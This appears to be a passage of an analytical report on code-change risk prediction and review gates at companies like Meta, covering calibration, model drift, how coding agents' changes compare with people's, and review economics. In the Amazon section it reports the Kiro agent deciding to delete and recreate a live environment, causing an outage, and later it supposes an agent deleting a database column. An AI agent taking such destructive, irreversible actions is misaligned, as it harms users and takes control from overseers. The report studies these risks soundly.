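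The choice of commits could have had a similar effect. The 149 risky commits came from the 40 software packages with the most incident-related changes, and the paper doesn't specify where the 2,831 safe ones came from. If many came from other packages, the models could have learned to tell packages apart. Training on earlier commits and testing on later ones would resolve much of this uncertainty, and Kurup and colleagues plan to do that.

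Other evidence is more favourable to volume as a predictor. Shahini, Bartel and Pohl (2025), in *On the calibration of Just-in-time Defect Prediction*, tested LApredict, a logistic regression that relies mainly on the number of added lines. On changes to Qt and OpenStack, two large open-source projects, it gave a faulty change a higher score than a clean one about 75% of the time. Prime Video's result is therefore not enough reason for another company to ignore volume.

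### What a single number leaves out

A reviewer who learns that a diff is among the riskiest 5% doesn't know which part might fail, how badly, or why. Meta's review tool therefore lists reasons next to the score, such as a very short test plan or earlier incidents in the same file. In the example Liu and colleagues show, the only explanation for the language model's part of the score is that the model "predicts high risk based on diff content".

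The listed reasons are also associated with incidents rather than causes of them. Diffs with thorough test plans may cause fewer incidents because their authors are careful engineers. An author who adds a few lines to the test plan might lower the risk score without making the change safer.

To help reviewers find the risky part of a diff, Liu and colleagues used the model's attention weights, which show roughly how much the model drew on each piece of the text to produce the score. They added up the weights for each block of neighbouring changed lines and highlighted the top two blocks. In 54% of the diffs that had caused outages, the highlighted blocks included a line that experts blamed. These blocks made up 26% of the changed lines. Random highlights of that size would probably include a single faulty line about a quarter of the time, so the method has some value. The paper doesn't give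 the number of diffs, but nearly all its percentages are multiples of 1/26, so the sample may have been very small.

Of 55 responses from engineers to the highlights, 48 were negative, although people with complaints may have been more likely to respond. Some highlights pointed to test files or standard boilerplate. Attention weights also don't show whether a block raised or lowered the risk score, so a highlighted block might have lowered it.

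Highlighting wouldn't help with the timeout change, which has only one changed line. The reviewer needs to know about checkout, which isn't in the diff.

The score also doesn't reflect how much damage an incident would do. Meta's training labels are only 0 or 1, so a ten-minute outage counts the same as one that lasts all day. Scores learned from past incidents give little information about new kinds of failure. Changing one number in one file resembles thousands of harmless edits by most of the usual measures.

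### When a score can be read as a probability

A company that wants to hold the riskiest 10% of diffs only needs a score that ranks them well. To weigh the chance of an incident against the effort of a review, it also needs the score to be calibrated, meaning that it matches how often diffs with that score cause incidents.

Meta's training method makes the raw scores far too high for that. One in six diffs in the resampled training data was harmful, compared with about one in 600 in the test data. If a model is well calibrated on the resampled data, a standard correction uses odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't:

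real odds = odds from the score × (real harmful-to-harmless ratio / ratio in training)

Here the factor in brackets is 0.0017 / 0.2, or 0.0085. A score of 0.5 therefore means a risk of about 0.8%, and a score of 0.9 means about 7%. The correction doesn't change the ranking, so the capture rates stay the same.

Shahini and colleagues measured how far just-in-time models are from being calibrated, and whether a correction learned from data helps. In Platt scaling, researchers take q, the logarithm of the odds from the score, and use a separate set of changes with known outcomes to fit two numbers, a and b:

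corrected probability = 1 / (1 + e^−(aq + b))

The correction for Meta's resampling is the special case in which a is 1 and b is about −4.8. The table shows the expected calibration error before and after Platt scaling:

| Model | OpenStack | Qt |
|---|---|---|
| DeepJIT, a neural network that reads the change and its description | 35% → 2% | 33% → 2% |
| CodeBERT4JIT, based on a small language model | 12% → 4% | 8% → 2% |
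| LApredict | 9% → 8% | 3% → 3% |

Temperature scaling, a simpler method that fixes b at 0, did not reduce DeepJIT's error. With b at 0, a score of 0.5 always stays at 0.5, so the method can't correct scores that are consistently too high.

A low calibration error doesn't make a score useful. LApredict had the lowest calibration error on Qt but found only 2.4% of the faulty changes at the usual threshold of 0.5. If Meta gave every diff a score of 0.2%, the calibration error would be close to zero, but the scores wouldn't help anyone choose which diffs to review.

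### How scores wear out

Using a risk score means assuming that future changes will fail for the same reasons as past ones. McIntosh and Kamei (2018), in *Are Fix-Inducing Changes a Moving Target?*, tested this on 37,524 changes to Qt and OpenStack. A year after training, their models had become considerably worse at ranking changes by risk and less well calibrated. The importance of size and experience also rose and fell over time. McIntosh and Kamei recommend retraining with data from the last three months.

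That is harder when the aim is to predict incidents, because three months of diffs from one part of Meta contained only 305, and a change that fails slowly, as Microsoft's July fix did, would still count as safe. Meta's test ended five months after the training data did, so it doesn't show how the score holds up over a year.

Coding agents are likely to make learned risk scores go out of date faster. Adams and colleagues report that the average diff landed by a person at Meta roughly doubled in size within a year. If agents make large changes easy to write, diff size no longer indicates risk the way it did when the model was trained. The feature "Number of diffs previously landed by the author" indicated experience when authors were people, but an agent can land thousands of diffs without remembering any of them.

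Using a risk score can also bias the data used to train the next model. When Meta holds a risky diff and the author fixes it, the diff never causes an incident, so a model trained on the later records could learn that such diffs are safe. To avoid this, a company would have to keep the original version of each held diff and a record of any problems the reviewers found in it.

Percentile thresholds can hide an overall rise in risk. Meta now expresses its risk limits as percentiles, so a limit of 50 admits the half of diffs with the lowest scores. It uses these limits when it lets some changes land without human review. If every diff became twice as risky, the same half would still qualify. To detect the increase, Meta would have to track how many of the admitted diffs later cause incidents.

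## Whether agents' changes fail differently from people's

Meta tested its risk score on diffs from 2023, and the changes Kamei and colleagues studied are at least ten years older. People wrote nearly all of the changes in both sets. A score learned from them may not suit agents' changes, which might go wrong for other reasons or at a different rate. The recall of tools like Ripple and Athena was also measured on people's bug fixes.

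### Features that change their meaning

A risk score can misjudge agents' changes even if they are exactly as risky as people's, because some of its features describe the author. Suppose a score trained on people's changes halves the predicted odds of an incident with every tenfold increase in the number of changes the author has landed. If a person has landed 100 changes and an agent's account has landed 100,000, the predicted odds for the agent's edit are an eighth of those for the same edit by the person.

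Many agents don't have their own accounts. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) points out that OpenAI's Codex commits under the login of the developer who runs it, and that fewer than 2% of its commits carry any marker. A score would treat that work as the developer's own. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) looked at pull requests for files that set up servers and networks. Of the 38,621 that it attributed to agents, 72% didn't disclose the agent. The "human" changes in other studies may therefore include some agents' work, which would make any difference between agents and people look smaller.

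| Feature | What it can indicate when a person is the author | What is different when an agent is |
|---|---|---|
| Number of earlier changes | Familiarity with the code | The total may cover runs that share no memory, or belong to the developer who assigned the task |
| Earlier reverts | Carelessness, or a habit of taking on hard tasks | A newer model may have replaced the one that made the mistakes |
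| Size of the change | How much the author had to keep in mind | Extra lines take an agent little effort |
| Time of day | A tired author, or few colleagues awake to notice a failure | Agents don't tire, but their colleagues may still be asleep |
| Time in review | How hard reviewers found the change | A quick approval may come from another agent |
| History and complexity of the files | How easily this code breaks | Probably little |

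Agents' changes differ in size from people's, but not always in the same direction. In the infrastructure study, the median pull request had 71 changed lines when written by a person, 247 when written by a disclosed agent and 302 when written by an undisclosed one. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite another study in which agents' pull requests were smaller than people's. A company would have to relearn how size relates to failure from its own agents' changes.

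Review has changed for people's pull requests as well as agents'. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) compared the two in repositories that receive both. Among pull requests that had any review, 58% of agents' had comments only from other agents, and 53% of people's had comments only from agents. A score that uses the number of review comments may therefore need retraining even for people's changes.

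*Will It Survive?* (2026) tried to predict which lines of agents' code someone would later modify. A model that used the file's size and recent changes ranked a modified line above an unmodified one 78% of the time, and did better than a model that used the text of the code. This is encouraging for scores based on file history, though most modifications are unrelated to faults.

The number of commits in a pull request may also help predict whether it will need a later fix. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that among agents' pull requests that changed the same number of files in the same repository, one with ten times as many commits had about six times the odds of needing a fix. Many commits are a sign that the task was hard for the agent. The link disappeared when they pooled all the repositories, so a general threshold such as "more than five commits" probably wouldn't work.

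### What agents' pull requests show

Most public comparisons use AIDev, a collection of pull requests by five agents: Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code. The first version, described in *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025), had 456,535 pull requests. The current one has 932,791, according to *VeeReview* (2026). AIDev also includes about 6,600 pull requests by people from popular repositories for comparison. The studies of popular repositories use ag,ents' pull requests from December 2024 to July 2025, written by models much weaker than today's.

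#### Breaking changes

A breaking change alters something that other code may rely on, such as a function's name or its arguments. Ferdous, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Safer Builders, Risky Maintainers*, searched for such changes in Python projects, using 4,798 pull requests by agents and 1,026 by people. They found them in 3.45% of the agents' file edits and 7.40% of the people's. Split by type of task, the results look different:

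| Task | Agents' file edits with a breaking change | People's |
|---|---|---|
| New features | 2.89% | 7.74% |
| Bug fixes | 2.69% | 5.32% |
| Performance | 4.12% | 0.90% |
| Refactoring | 6.72% | 4.36% |
| Chores (routine upkeep) | 9.35% | 4.95% |

Agents did worse at refactoring and maintenance, which are among the tasks companies most readily give them, as Meta does with RACER. But the tool Ferdous and colleagues built counts removing a public function as a breaking change even if nothing uses the function, so some of the agents' "breaking" maintenance changes may have deliberately removed dead code.

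The comparison matches tasks but not projects or pull request sizes. People's pull requests averaged 36 file edits and agents' averaged 5, so a few large reorganisations could account for many of the people's breaking changes. When whole pull requests are counted, 11.3% of agents' and 21.2% of people's contain breaking changes. Agents still do better on this measure, but partly because their pull requests are smaller.

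Ferdous and colleagues also checked whether agents' confidence scores predict breaking changes. The rate of breaking changes was 3.9% at a score of 8, 4.0% at 9 and 3.2% at 10, so the scores would be almost useless for gating changes. The paper doesn't explain how the scores were produced, so this is weak evidence about how well agents judge their own work.

#### Later fixes

Takerngsaksiri and colleagues compared agents' changes with people's in the same repositories. They paired each pull request that fixed a bug with an earlier one that had landed within the previous 30 days and edited at least one of the same files. To separate real repairs from edits that only happened to touch the same file, two people labelled a sample of the pairs and Claude Opus 4.8 judged the rest.

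Over the same period, 74 of 2,012 pull requests by agents (3.7%) needed a confirmed fix, compared with 95 of 4,063 by people (2.3%). Within repositories, the odds of needing a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' pull requests (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). This is some of the best public evidence that agents' changes fail more often, but the comparison doesn't match pull requests by task. The difference could arise because maintainers gave agents more bug-prone work or reviewed their changes less carefully, even if agents' code was no worse.

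As with SZZ, whether the shop's timeout change counts as a failure depends on where someone repairs it. A repair during the December rush would come too late to count.

#### Why comparisons need the same repositories

In the infrastructure study, the comparison between agents and people depends on the choice of repositories. Within the same repositories, the undisclosed agents' merge rate was 4 percentage points lower than people's. Across all repositories it was higher, at 87.4% compared with 78.9%, because the agents had been more active in projects that accept most pull requests.

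Studies of how long code stays unmodified have the same problem. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, report that some studies found agents' code lasts as long as people's or longer, while others found it gets modified sooner. They tried 88 combinations of measurement choices on the same 854,139 lines. For agents that a developer supervises, mostly Copilot, the agents' code tended to last longer than people's, and the measurement choices changed the size of the difference but rarely its direction.

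For Devin, which works with less supervision, the result depended on the statistical method. When the researchers counted every line as independent evidence, 15 of 22 analyses across repositories showed that people or agents modified Devin's code significantly sooner than human-written code. But one commit can delete thousands of lines at once. When the researchers allowed for this, only 3 of the 22 results remained significant, no more than after shuffling the labels. They found no difference within repositories.

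Survival is also a poor measure of safety. A five-second timeout could stay in the code for years while causing lost payments, and someone may replace good code to add a new feature. The study by Xia and Miller, which Rahman and colleagues reran, counted repairs separately. Agents' lines were repaired at 1.49 times the rate of people's lines in the same repositories, but the finding depends on which edits researchers count as repairs. These studies don't report reverts separately, because undoing a change looks like any other deletion of its lines.

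#### Failed builds and rejected changes

*Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) summarises research showing that agents' pull requests are often rejected because builds or tests fail, because they are duplicates, or because reviewers never respond. Rahman and colleagues cite a study of 33,000 pull requests by agents, in which the unmerged ones failed automated checks more often than the merged ones. That comparison doesn't include people's pull requests, so it can't show whether agents fail checks more often than people do. TDAD's experiment measured broken tests directly, but no people were given the same tasks.

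Rejection doesn't always mean the code was wrong. In another study that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite, only 35.7% of rejected pull requests showed a clear failure by the agent.

*How Do Agents Perform Code Optimization?* (2025) compared agents' and people's pull requests on one kind of task, making programs faster. Maintainers merged 57% of the agents' pull requests and 65% of the people's. The median time to merge was under two minutes for agents and more than two and a half hours for people. It is hard to read a change carefully in two minutes, so a merge may be weaker evidence that a change is good when an agent wrote it.

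A gate that skips human review would also let through some changes that a maintainer would have rejected. Failure rates measured on merged pull requests could therefore be lower than the rate among changes the gate lets through, even if the agents and projects were the same.

### Before and after a project adopts agents

*AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) followed whole open-source projects as they started using agents and compared them with similar projects that didn't. Where agents were a project's first visible AI tool, monthly commits rose by 36% relative to the comparison projects, added lines by 77% and code complexity by 35%. In projects that already used AI inside their code editors, commits and added lines hardly changed, but complexity rose by 43%.

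This design avoids comparing an agent's easy tasks with a person's hard ones, because it counts everything in a project. But it measures complexity rather than failures. Complex code is often harder to change safely, which could make later changes riskier regardless of who writes them. A comparison of individual pull requests would miss that effect, because it would attribute each failure to whoever wrote the change that failed.

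*A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026) divided 509 of the projects by whether they kept written instructions for AI tools in the repository. The 273 that did lost less quality after adopting agents. They were also more popular and active beforehand, so the instructions may be a sign of a well-run project rather than the reason for the smaller loss.

### What companies report

DORA, which surveys software teams every year, is a research programme at Google Cloud, and Google sells AI coding tools. DORA (2025) surveyed nearly 5,000 people in June and July 2025. Teams that used more AI delivered more software, but their releases also failed or needed urgent rework more often. Google Cloud (2025) says the volume of changes leads to this instability where testing and other controls are weak.

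These results come from people's own accounts of their teams, and the survey can't show that AI caused the instability. DORA's lead, Nathen Harvey, told TechTarget that the effects are relative and measured in standard deviations. They therefore can't be converted into incidents per thousand changes.

The sample calculation in DORA's 2026 report on the financial return from AI assumes that the share of changes that fail rises from 5% to 6% after a company adopts AI, at a cost of $344,000 in downtime, as InfoQ (2026) reports. DORA did not measure this rise, and users of the calculator can replace it.

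Companies that sell tools for finding or fixing faults paid for several more alarming surveys:

| Who paid | What it sells | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undo | Debugging tools | 300 engineering leaders at large US and UK companies, July–August 2026 | 81% had an incident or outage linked to AI coding tools within six months |
| Qodo | AI code review | 500 engineers and leaders at large US companies, March 2026 | 89% had at least one AI-related incident |
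| New Relic | Monitoring of live software | Technology leaders | 78% reported more incidents once AI code shipped |

The research firm Coleman Parkes conducted the Undo survey described in *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), according to InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026). Censuswide ran the survey for Qodo's *89% of Enterprise Engineering Teams Have Experienced an AI-Generated Code Incident*. In New Relic's *The 2026 State of AI Coding Report* (2026), most respondents rated AI code above people's code at review, so problems may appear only after release.

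The 81% sounds like a high failure rate, but a large company can reach it with very safe changes. If each change has a probability p of causing an incident, the chance of at least one incident in n independent changes is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At Meta's rate of about two incidents per thousand diffs, a company that lands 830 changes would have about an 81% chance of at least one incident, whether AI or people wrote them. A large company can land that many AI-assisted changes well within six months. The reported 81% has no comparable figure for changes written by people, so it shows that AI-linked incidents are common among companies but not that AI-written changes are unusually risky.

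#### Measured rates

Data from companies' own systems should be better evidence than opinions, but they also need careful interpretation. Faros, which sells software for measuring engineering work, collected two years of records from 22,000 developers. It reports that the ratio of incidents to pull requests more than tripled, rising by 242.7%. According to a blog post by goncalovelosa, the same report shows that monthly incidents rose by 57.9% and the merge rate of pull requests by 16.2%.

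These numbers are inconsistent if they are simple totals. If incidents rose by 57.9% and merged pull requests by 16.2%, the ratio would rise by only about 36%. For it to rise by 242.7%, the number of pull requests would have had to fall by more than half. Faros may have averaged the ratios of different companies, in which case a few companies that started with very few incidents could have raised the average a lot. The 242.7% is therefore not a sound estimate of the extra risk of an AI-written change.

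*Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (Confident Commit, 2026) describes an analysis by the build and test company CircleCI of more than 22 million automated runs from August 2026. Builds of the main shared code were succeeding more often again after a five-year low, and teams were repairing broken builds sooner. Better models, better checks or more cautious teams could all have contributed, and code that builds successfully can still cause an incident.

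### The Amazon incidents

Amazon's outages of 2025 and 2026 are the best-known incidents blamed on coding agents. They also show how much remains unexplained when an incident is blamed on an agent.

In December 2025, an Amazon Web Services tool that shows customers what they are spending was unavailable for 13 hours. The Financial Times reported that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes, and that it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". GeekWire said the newspaper had spoken to four people familiar with the matter. A senior employee called this outage and a second one "small but entirely foreseeable".

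Amazon replied that the cause was "user error", because someone had misconfigured a role, the set of permissions that sets what a user or tool may do. The disruption affected one service in one of 39 regions, and Amazon received no customer inquiries about it. Amazon denied that a second event had affected AWS, and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that it had happened elsewhere in Amazon. The company has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

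The two accounts of the December disruption can both be true. The permissions were the underlying fault, and the agent's decision to delete the environment was the trigger. A person with the same permissions could have done the same damage, as Amazon says, but that doesn't show a person would have been as likely to delete the environment.

The second dispute concerned Amazon's shop, whose website and app were down for nearly six hours in March 2026 after what the company called a "software code deployment". The Financial Times, in *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, quoted an internal briefing note that described a "trend of incidents" and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. The newspaper also reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior colleague's approval for AI-assisted changes. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*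 (Roytburg, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that the reference to AI-assisted changes was removed before the meeting.

Amazon says that only one of the incidents under review involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that one case, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also says that AWS was not involved and that reports of new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools are false.

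Other internal documents, reported by Business Insider and summarised by NDTV, describe a 90-day programme for about 335 critical systems, under which two people must review every change. Because that rule covers all changes, Amazon could tighten its approvals without adding a rule specifically for AI. According to the same report, Amazon's AI assistant Q contributed to an incident on 2 March that resulted in 120,000 lost orders, and a larger incident on 5 March, with 6.3 million lost orders, followed a change that someone deployed without formal approval.

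Whether these count as AI incidents depends on the definition:

| Definition of an AI incident | Kiro disruption | Wiki incident, by Amazon's account |
|---|---|---|
| AI wrote faulty code | Not in either side's account | No |
| An AI tool acted or gave advice that led to the failure | Yes, according to the Financial Times | Yes |
| Only an AI tool could have caused the failure | No | No |

Amazon's statements stress the first and last definitions, while the newspaper's reports fit the middle one. Last Week in AWS mocked the company for treating bad advice from an AI as something other than an AI problem. The distinction does matter for predicting the effects of code changes, because a gate that checks diffs might have missed both the advice from the wiki and Kiro's decision to delete an environment. Limits on permissions would have helped more against the deletion.

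A database entry can omit the fact that its label is disputed. The incident monitor run by the OECD, an international organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has an AI-generated entry titled *AI-Assisted Code Changes Cause Major Outages at Amazon* (2026). It attributes the outages to inadequate review of AI-generated code and includes AWS among those involved, but Amazon denies both claims.

To tell whether AI makes incidents more likely, someone would need to know how many changes engineers made with and without AI, and how many of each caused an incident. Even perfect labels on incidents would supply only the second set of numbers. Amazon told The Register that it had seen no "compelling evidence that incidents are more common with AI tools", but gave no data.

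### More changes, more incidents

A company can have more incidents even if agents' changes are no riskier than people's. If N changes land in a month and a share p of them cause an incident, the expected number of incidents is

N × p

A team that lands 1,000 changes a month, with two incidents per thousand changes, has two incidents a month. If agents raise the number of changes to 2,500 and the risk of each stays the same, the team has five. Its customers see the service fail 2.5 times as often, even though a gate's records show no increase in risk per change.

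*30 to 70 PRs a Day*, from the monitoring software company Honeycomb, reports that merges on its busiest weekdays rose from about 30 to about 74, while AI's share of new code went from almost nothing to at least 82.6%. Incidents grew roughly in line with the number of changes. That suggests the risk per change stayed about the same, although Honeycomb also worked on its safeguards at the same time, which could have hidden a rise. To keep incidents level with 74 merges instead of 30, Honeycomb would have had to cut the risk per change by about 59%. At Meta, where changes per developer rose 51%, the cut would need to be about a third if the number of developers stayed the same.

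The risk per change also depends on how the work is divided. Suppose an agent splits one large change, with a three in a thousand risk of causing an incident, into three small ones with a risk of one in a thousand each. The rate per change falls by two thirds, but the expected number of incidents is the same. A company that compares agents with people should therefore also count incidents per completed task.

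Incidents could grow faster than the number of changes if some happen only when two changes interact. Thirty changes in a day form 435 possible pairs, and 74 form 2,701, about six times as many. Honeycomb's incidents grew roughly in proportion to its changes, which gives no sign that interactions caused most of them, but interactions could matter more in a system whose parts depend heavily on each other. A risk score computed from one diff at a time can't detect them.

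Spotify also more than doubled its monthly merged changes with AI, according to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026). The company responded by changing its testing, its monitoring and its capacity to undo releases. Faster reverts limit how long each faulty change does damage, but they don't reduce the number of faulty changes that are merged.

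## What prediction errors cost at a gate

A gate is a rule that lands a change automatically, sends it to a person for review or blocks it. It can err by holding a harmless change, which wastes a reviewer's time and delays the author, or by letting a harmful one through, which may cause an incident. A stricter gate holds more harmless changes and lets fewer harmful ones through. To choose a threshold, a company has to know how many of each error to expect and how much harm each one does.

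### The two errors in Meta's test set

Meta's test set in *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* had 305 incidents in 181,052 changes, a base rate of 0.17%, or one in 594. Applying the best model's capture rates to those totals gives these counts:

| Share of changes held | Changes held | Incidents caught | Incidents missed | Changes held per incident caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riskiest 5% | 9,053 | 80 | 225 | 113 |
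| Riskiest 10% | 18,105 | 129 | 176 | 140 |
| Riskiest 50% | 90,526 | 270 | 35 | 335 |

"Caught" here means only that the gate held the change. Somebody still has to find the fault in it.

As the gate widens, it catches fewer incidents per held change. Going from 5% to 10% catches 49 more incidents, with 185 more changes held for each one. Going from 10% to 50% catches another 141, with 514 more held for each. The score separates the riskier half of changes from the safer half well, since the riskier half has one incident in every 335 changes, nearly eight times the rate in the safer half. But the safer half still contains 35 incidents, about one in every 2,600 changes.

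### Why most held changes are harmless

With the 5% gate, more than 99% of the held changes are false alarms. The ranking isn't bad, since the gate holds 26.2% of the harmful changes and only about 5% of the harmless ones. But there are 593 harmless changes for each harmful one. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) gives the general formula, where p is the base rate, TPR the share of harmful cases that a model flags and FPR the share of harmless cases that it flags:

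precision = p × TPR / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR)

For Meta's 5% gate, precision is 0.9%. If half of all changes were harmful, the same error rates would give a precision of 84%. This is why *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) warns that precision can mislead when a test contains a higher share of harmful cases than real life does.

Even a model that ranked changes perfectly could reach a precision of only 3.4% at this gate, because the gate holds 9,053 changes and only 305 changes are harmful. For half of the held changes to be harmful while the gate still catches 80 incidents, it would have to hold only about 160 changes.

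A gate with low precision can still be worth using. For example, reading 113 changes to stop one incident may be worth the effort if that incident would have taken down a payment system.

### When a review pays for itself

Let p be the chance that a change will cause an incident, q the chance that a review catches the fault, H the harm the incident would do and c the cost of the review. A review prevents p × q × H of harm on average, so it pays when

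p × q × H > c

Dividing by q × H gives the threshold for p:

p > c / (q × H)

*Decision curve analysis*, a paper on evaluating medical tests, uses the same idea. It defines the threshold probability as the lowest predicted risk at which a doctor or patient would choose to act. It also notes that a model can rank patients better than its rival and still be the wrong one to use if its probabilities are inaccurate, which applies to p here as well.

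Suppose a review costs $50, an average incident costs $100,000 and a reviewer catches 30% of the faults. These figures are invented. The threshold is then 50 / (0.3 × 100,000), or 0.17%. The next table applies the formula to the bands of Meta's test set, with two lower values of q for reviewers who are tired or rushed:

| Band | Chance of an incident | Harm prevented per review, q = 0.3 | q = 0.1 | q = 0.05 |
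|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riskiest 5% | 0.88% | $265 | $88 | $44 |
| Next 5% | 0.54% | $162 | $54 | $27 |
| Next 40% | 0.19% | $58 | $19 | $10 |
| Safest 50% | 0.04% | $12 | $4 | $2 |

At $50 a review, it pays to hold the riskier half of changes when q is 0.3, the riskiest 10% when q is 0.1, and none when q is 0.05. As q falls, the threshold for holding a change rises from 0.17% to 0.5% to 1%, even though the changes are equally dangerous in all three cases.

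A company with tired reviewers would do better to raise q than to conclude that it can safely release more changes. Holding fewer changes for review may help. If reviewers check half of all changes and catch 10% of the faults, they stop 27 incidents. If they check only the riskiest 5% and catch 40%, they stop 32 incidents with a tenth of the reviews.

The figures in the table also apply only when each review is added to ordinary peer review. Meta's changes normally go through peer review before release, so the 305 incidents came from changes that reviewers had failed to stop. If a gate waives the only review, the relevant risk is that of an unreviewed change, which is p / (1 − q). Incident records understate this risk more when reviewers catch a larger share of harmful changes. If ordinary review catches 30% of them, the 35 incidents in the safest half would have been 50 without it. Waiving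 review there would add 15 incidents, at a cost of $1.5 million, and save $4.5 million of reviewers' time. But if ordinary review catches 60%, waiving it adds about 52 incidents and costs more than it saves.

### How much does review catch?

There is no good measurement of q for incidents. The nearest evidence comes from experiments with planted faults.

In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), 29 professional developers reviewed small programs and found a median of 50% of the planted issues. An automated review by ChatGPT didn't raise that figure, because the developers mostly looked where it had commented. An unaided review took 42 minutes on average, so the invented $50 would pay for one at about $70 an hour.

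People do worse when an agent's faulty code has already passed its checks. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people worked on programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes produced code with a hidden fault. They knew that passing the checks didn't guarantee correct code, but they fixed only 28 of the 71 hidden faults (39%). They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the misses, so a reviewer's confidence is little use as a second gate. The advanced programmers, a minority of the participants, fixed 57%.

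Both experiments probably overstate q at a real gate, because faults were common in them and people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) cites visual search experiments in which the miss rate rose from 10% to 30–40% purely because targets became rarer. Radiologists and airport screeners showed a similar pattern to novices. Reading code is a different task, but a reviewer at Meta's 5% gate would see one harmful change in 113, about as rare as the rarest targets in the experiments the paper analysed.

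The same research found that short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback on each answer, made searchers more willing to report a target afterwards. As a similar remedy, a company could plant known faults in some of the changes it sends for review and remove the faults before the changes land. This would also let the company measure q.

Volume probably lowers q too. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of about 200 developers, 69% agreed that line-by-line review can't keep up with agents' code, and 51% found it hard to spot problems in code that looks plausible. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that human reviewers of open-source AI projects left fewer comments per thousand changed lines as the amount of code grew. This is only weak evidence, because fewer comments could also mean cleaner code.

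At Meta, experts examined the incidents that followed automated review. They appear, from Adams and colleagues' report, to have judged that a human reviewer would have detected none of them. For those changes q would be close to zero, and skipping human review would have lost nothing. But Adams and colleagues don't give the number of incidents, and the judgement is Meta's own.

#### AI reviewers

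AI reviewers have improved quickly. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) traced 1,800 known bugs to the changes that introduced them and had AI agents review those changes. On the 1,000 open-source cases, Claude Opus 5 named the bug in its first five comments 71.9% of the time, compared with 47.7% for Claude Opus 4.6, released about five months earlier. Both figures are much higher than the one third that the best reviewers found in CR-Bench-v2, though the two benchmarks use different bugs and rules.

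The most relevant figure for q is 64.2%, Opus 5's score on bugs that people found only after merging. Results were worse for large changes, for bugs that depend on distant code, and for a company's private code, where scores fell by up to 25.5%. The study didn't measure false alarms.

If an AI review costs $1 (another invented figure) and catches 64% of faults, the threshold falls to 0.0016%, far below the risk of the safest half of Meta's changes. By that reckoning, an AI should review every change, and the gate is needed only to select which ones a person also reads. The person's q is then the share of the faults missed by the AI that they catch, which may be small if both overlook the same things.

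Review prevents an incident only if the gate holds the change and the reviewer catches its fault. With a q of 0.3, review prevents about 27% of the incidents (0.885 × 0.3) at the 50% gate and 8% at the 5% gate.

### When one incident outweighs the rest

Incidents that cost $100,000 on average can vary widely in cost. Suppose 99 incidents in 100 cost $10,000 each and the other costs $9 million. The average is about $100,000, and the one large incident accounts for 90% of the total. A company with 20 incidents on record has an 82% chance of never having had a $9 million one. In that case it would estimate H at $10,000, set its threshold at 1.7% and conclude that not even the riskiest 5% of changes are worth a review.

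Real losses can be more lopsided than that. Statisticians often describe them with a power law, in which the chance that a loss exceeds x is

(m / x)^α

Here m is the smallest loss in the model and α is the tail index. If α is 1 or less, the average loss is infinite, so the average of recorded losses keeps climbing as more come in. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) cites estimates of α from 0.6 to 0.7 for losses from cyber incidents and from 0.7 to 1.2 for banks' operational losses. When α is 0.65, losses ten times as large are only about 4.5 times as rare, so the largest losses account for most of the total.

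Neither category is the same as outages caused by code changes, and no real loss is infinite. But CrowdStrike's faulty rule file shows how large losses in the tail can be. Reuters' *Fortune 500 firms to see $5.4 billion in CrowdStrike losses* (2024) reports the insurer Parametrix's estimate that the file would cost Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion. Those losses fell on companies other than CrowdStrike, and a software maker that counts only its own losses will set H too low for everyone who relies on its software.

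Ranking changes only by their chance of causing an incident, as Meta's score does, can put them in the wrong order when the potential harm varies widely. For example, a change to a help page with a 1% chance of a $1,000 problem has an expected harm of $10, while a change to login code with a 0.01% chance of a $50 million problem has an expected harm of $5,000. A gate that uses only the chance of an incident would hold the help page change and release the login change.

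#### Changes that nobody can undo

A revert stops further damage but doesn't repair what has already happened. It helps to split the harm into two parts:

H = h × t + L

Here h is the damage per hour, t is the time until somebody notices the problem and undoes the change, and L is the loss that remains afterwards. If checkout loses $20,000 an hour and the shop takes five hours to revert the timeout change, H is $100,000. If better monitoring lets the shop revert it within half an hour, H is $10,000. At $50 a review and a q of 0.3, no band of changes in Meta's test set would then justify a review, so for ordinary changes a faster revert may be worth more than a better prediction.

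None of that reduces L. Suppose an agent deletes a database column that it treats as unused, and the lost records are worth $2 million. Putting the old code back doesn't restore them. The threshold for such a change is 0.008%, a fifth of the risk of the average change in Meta's safest half, so a person should review it whatever its score. A rule requiring review of every change that deletes data, sends emails or makes payments is simpler than relying on a score.

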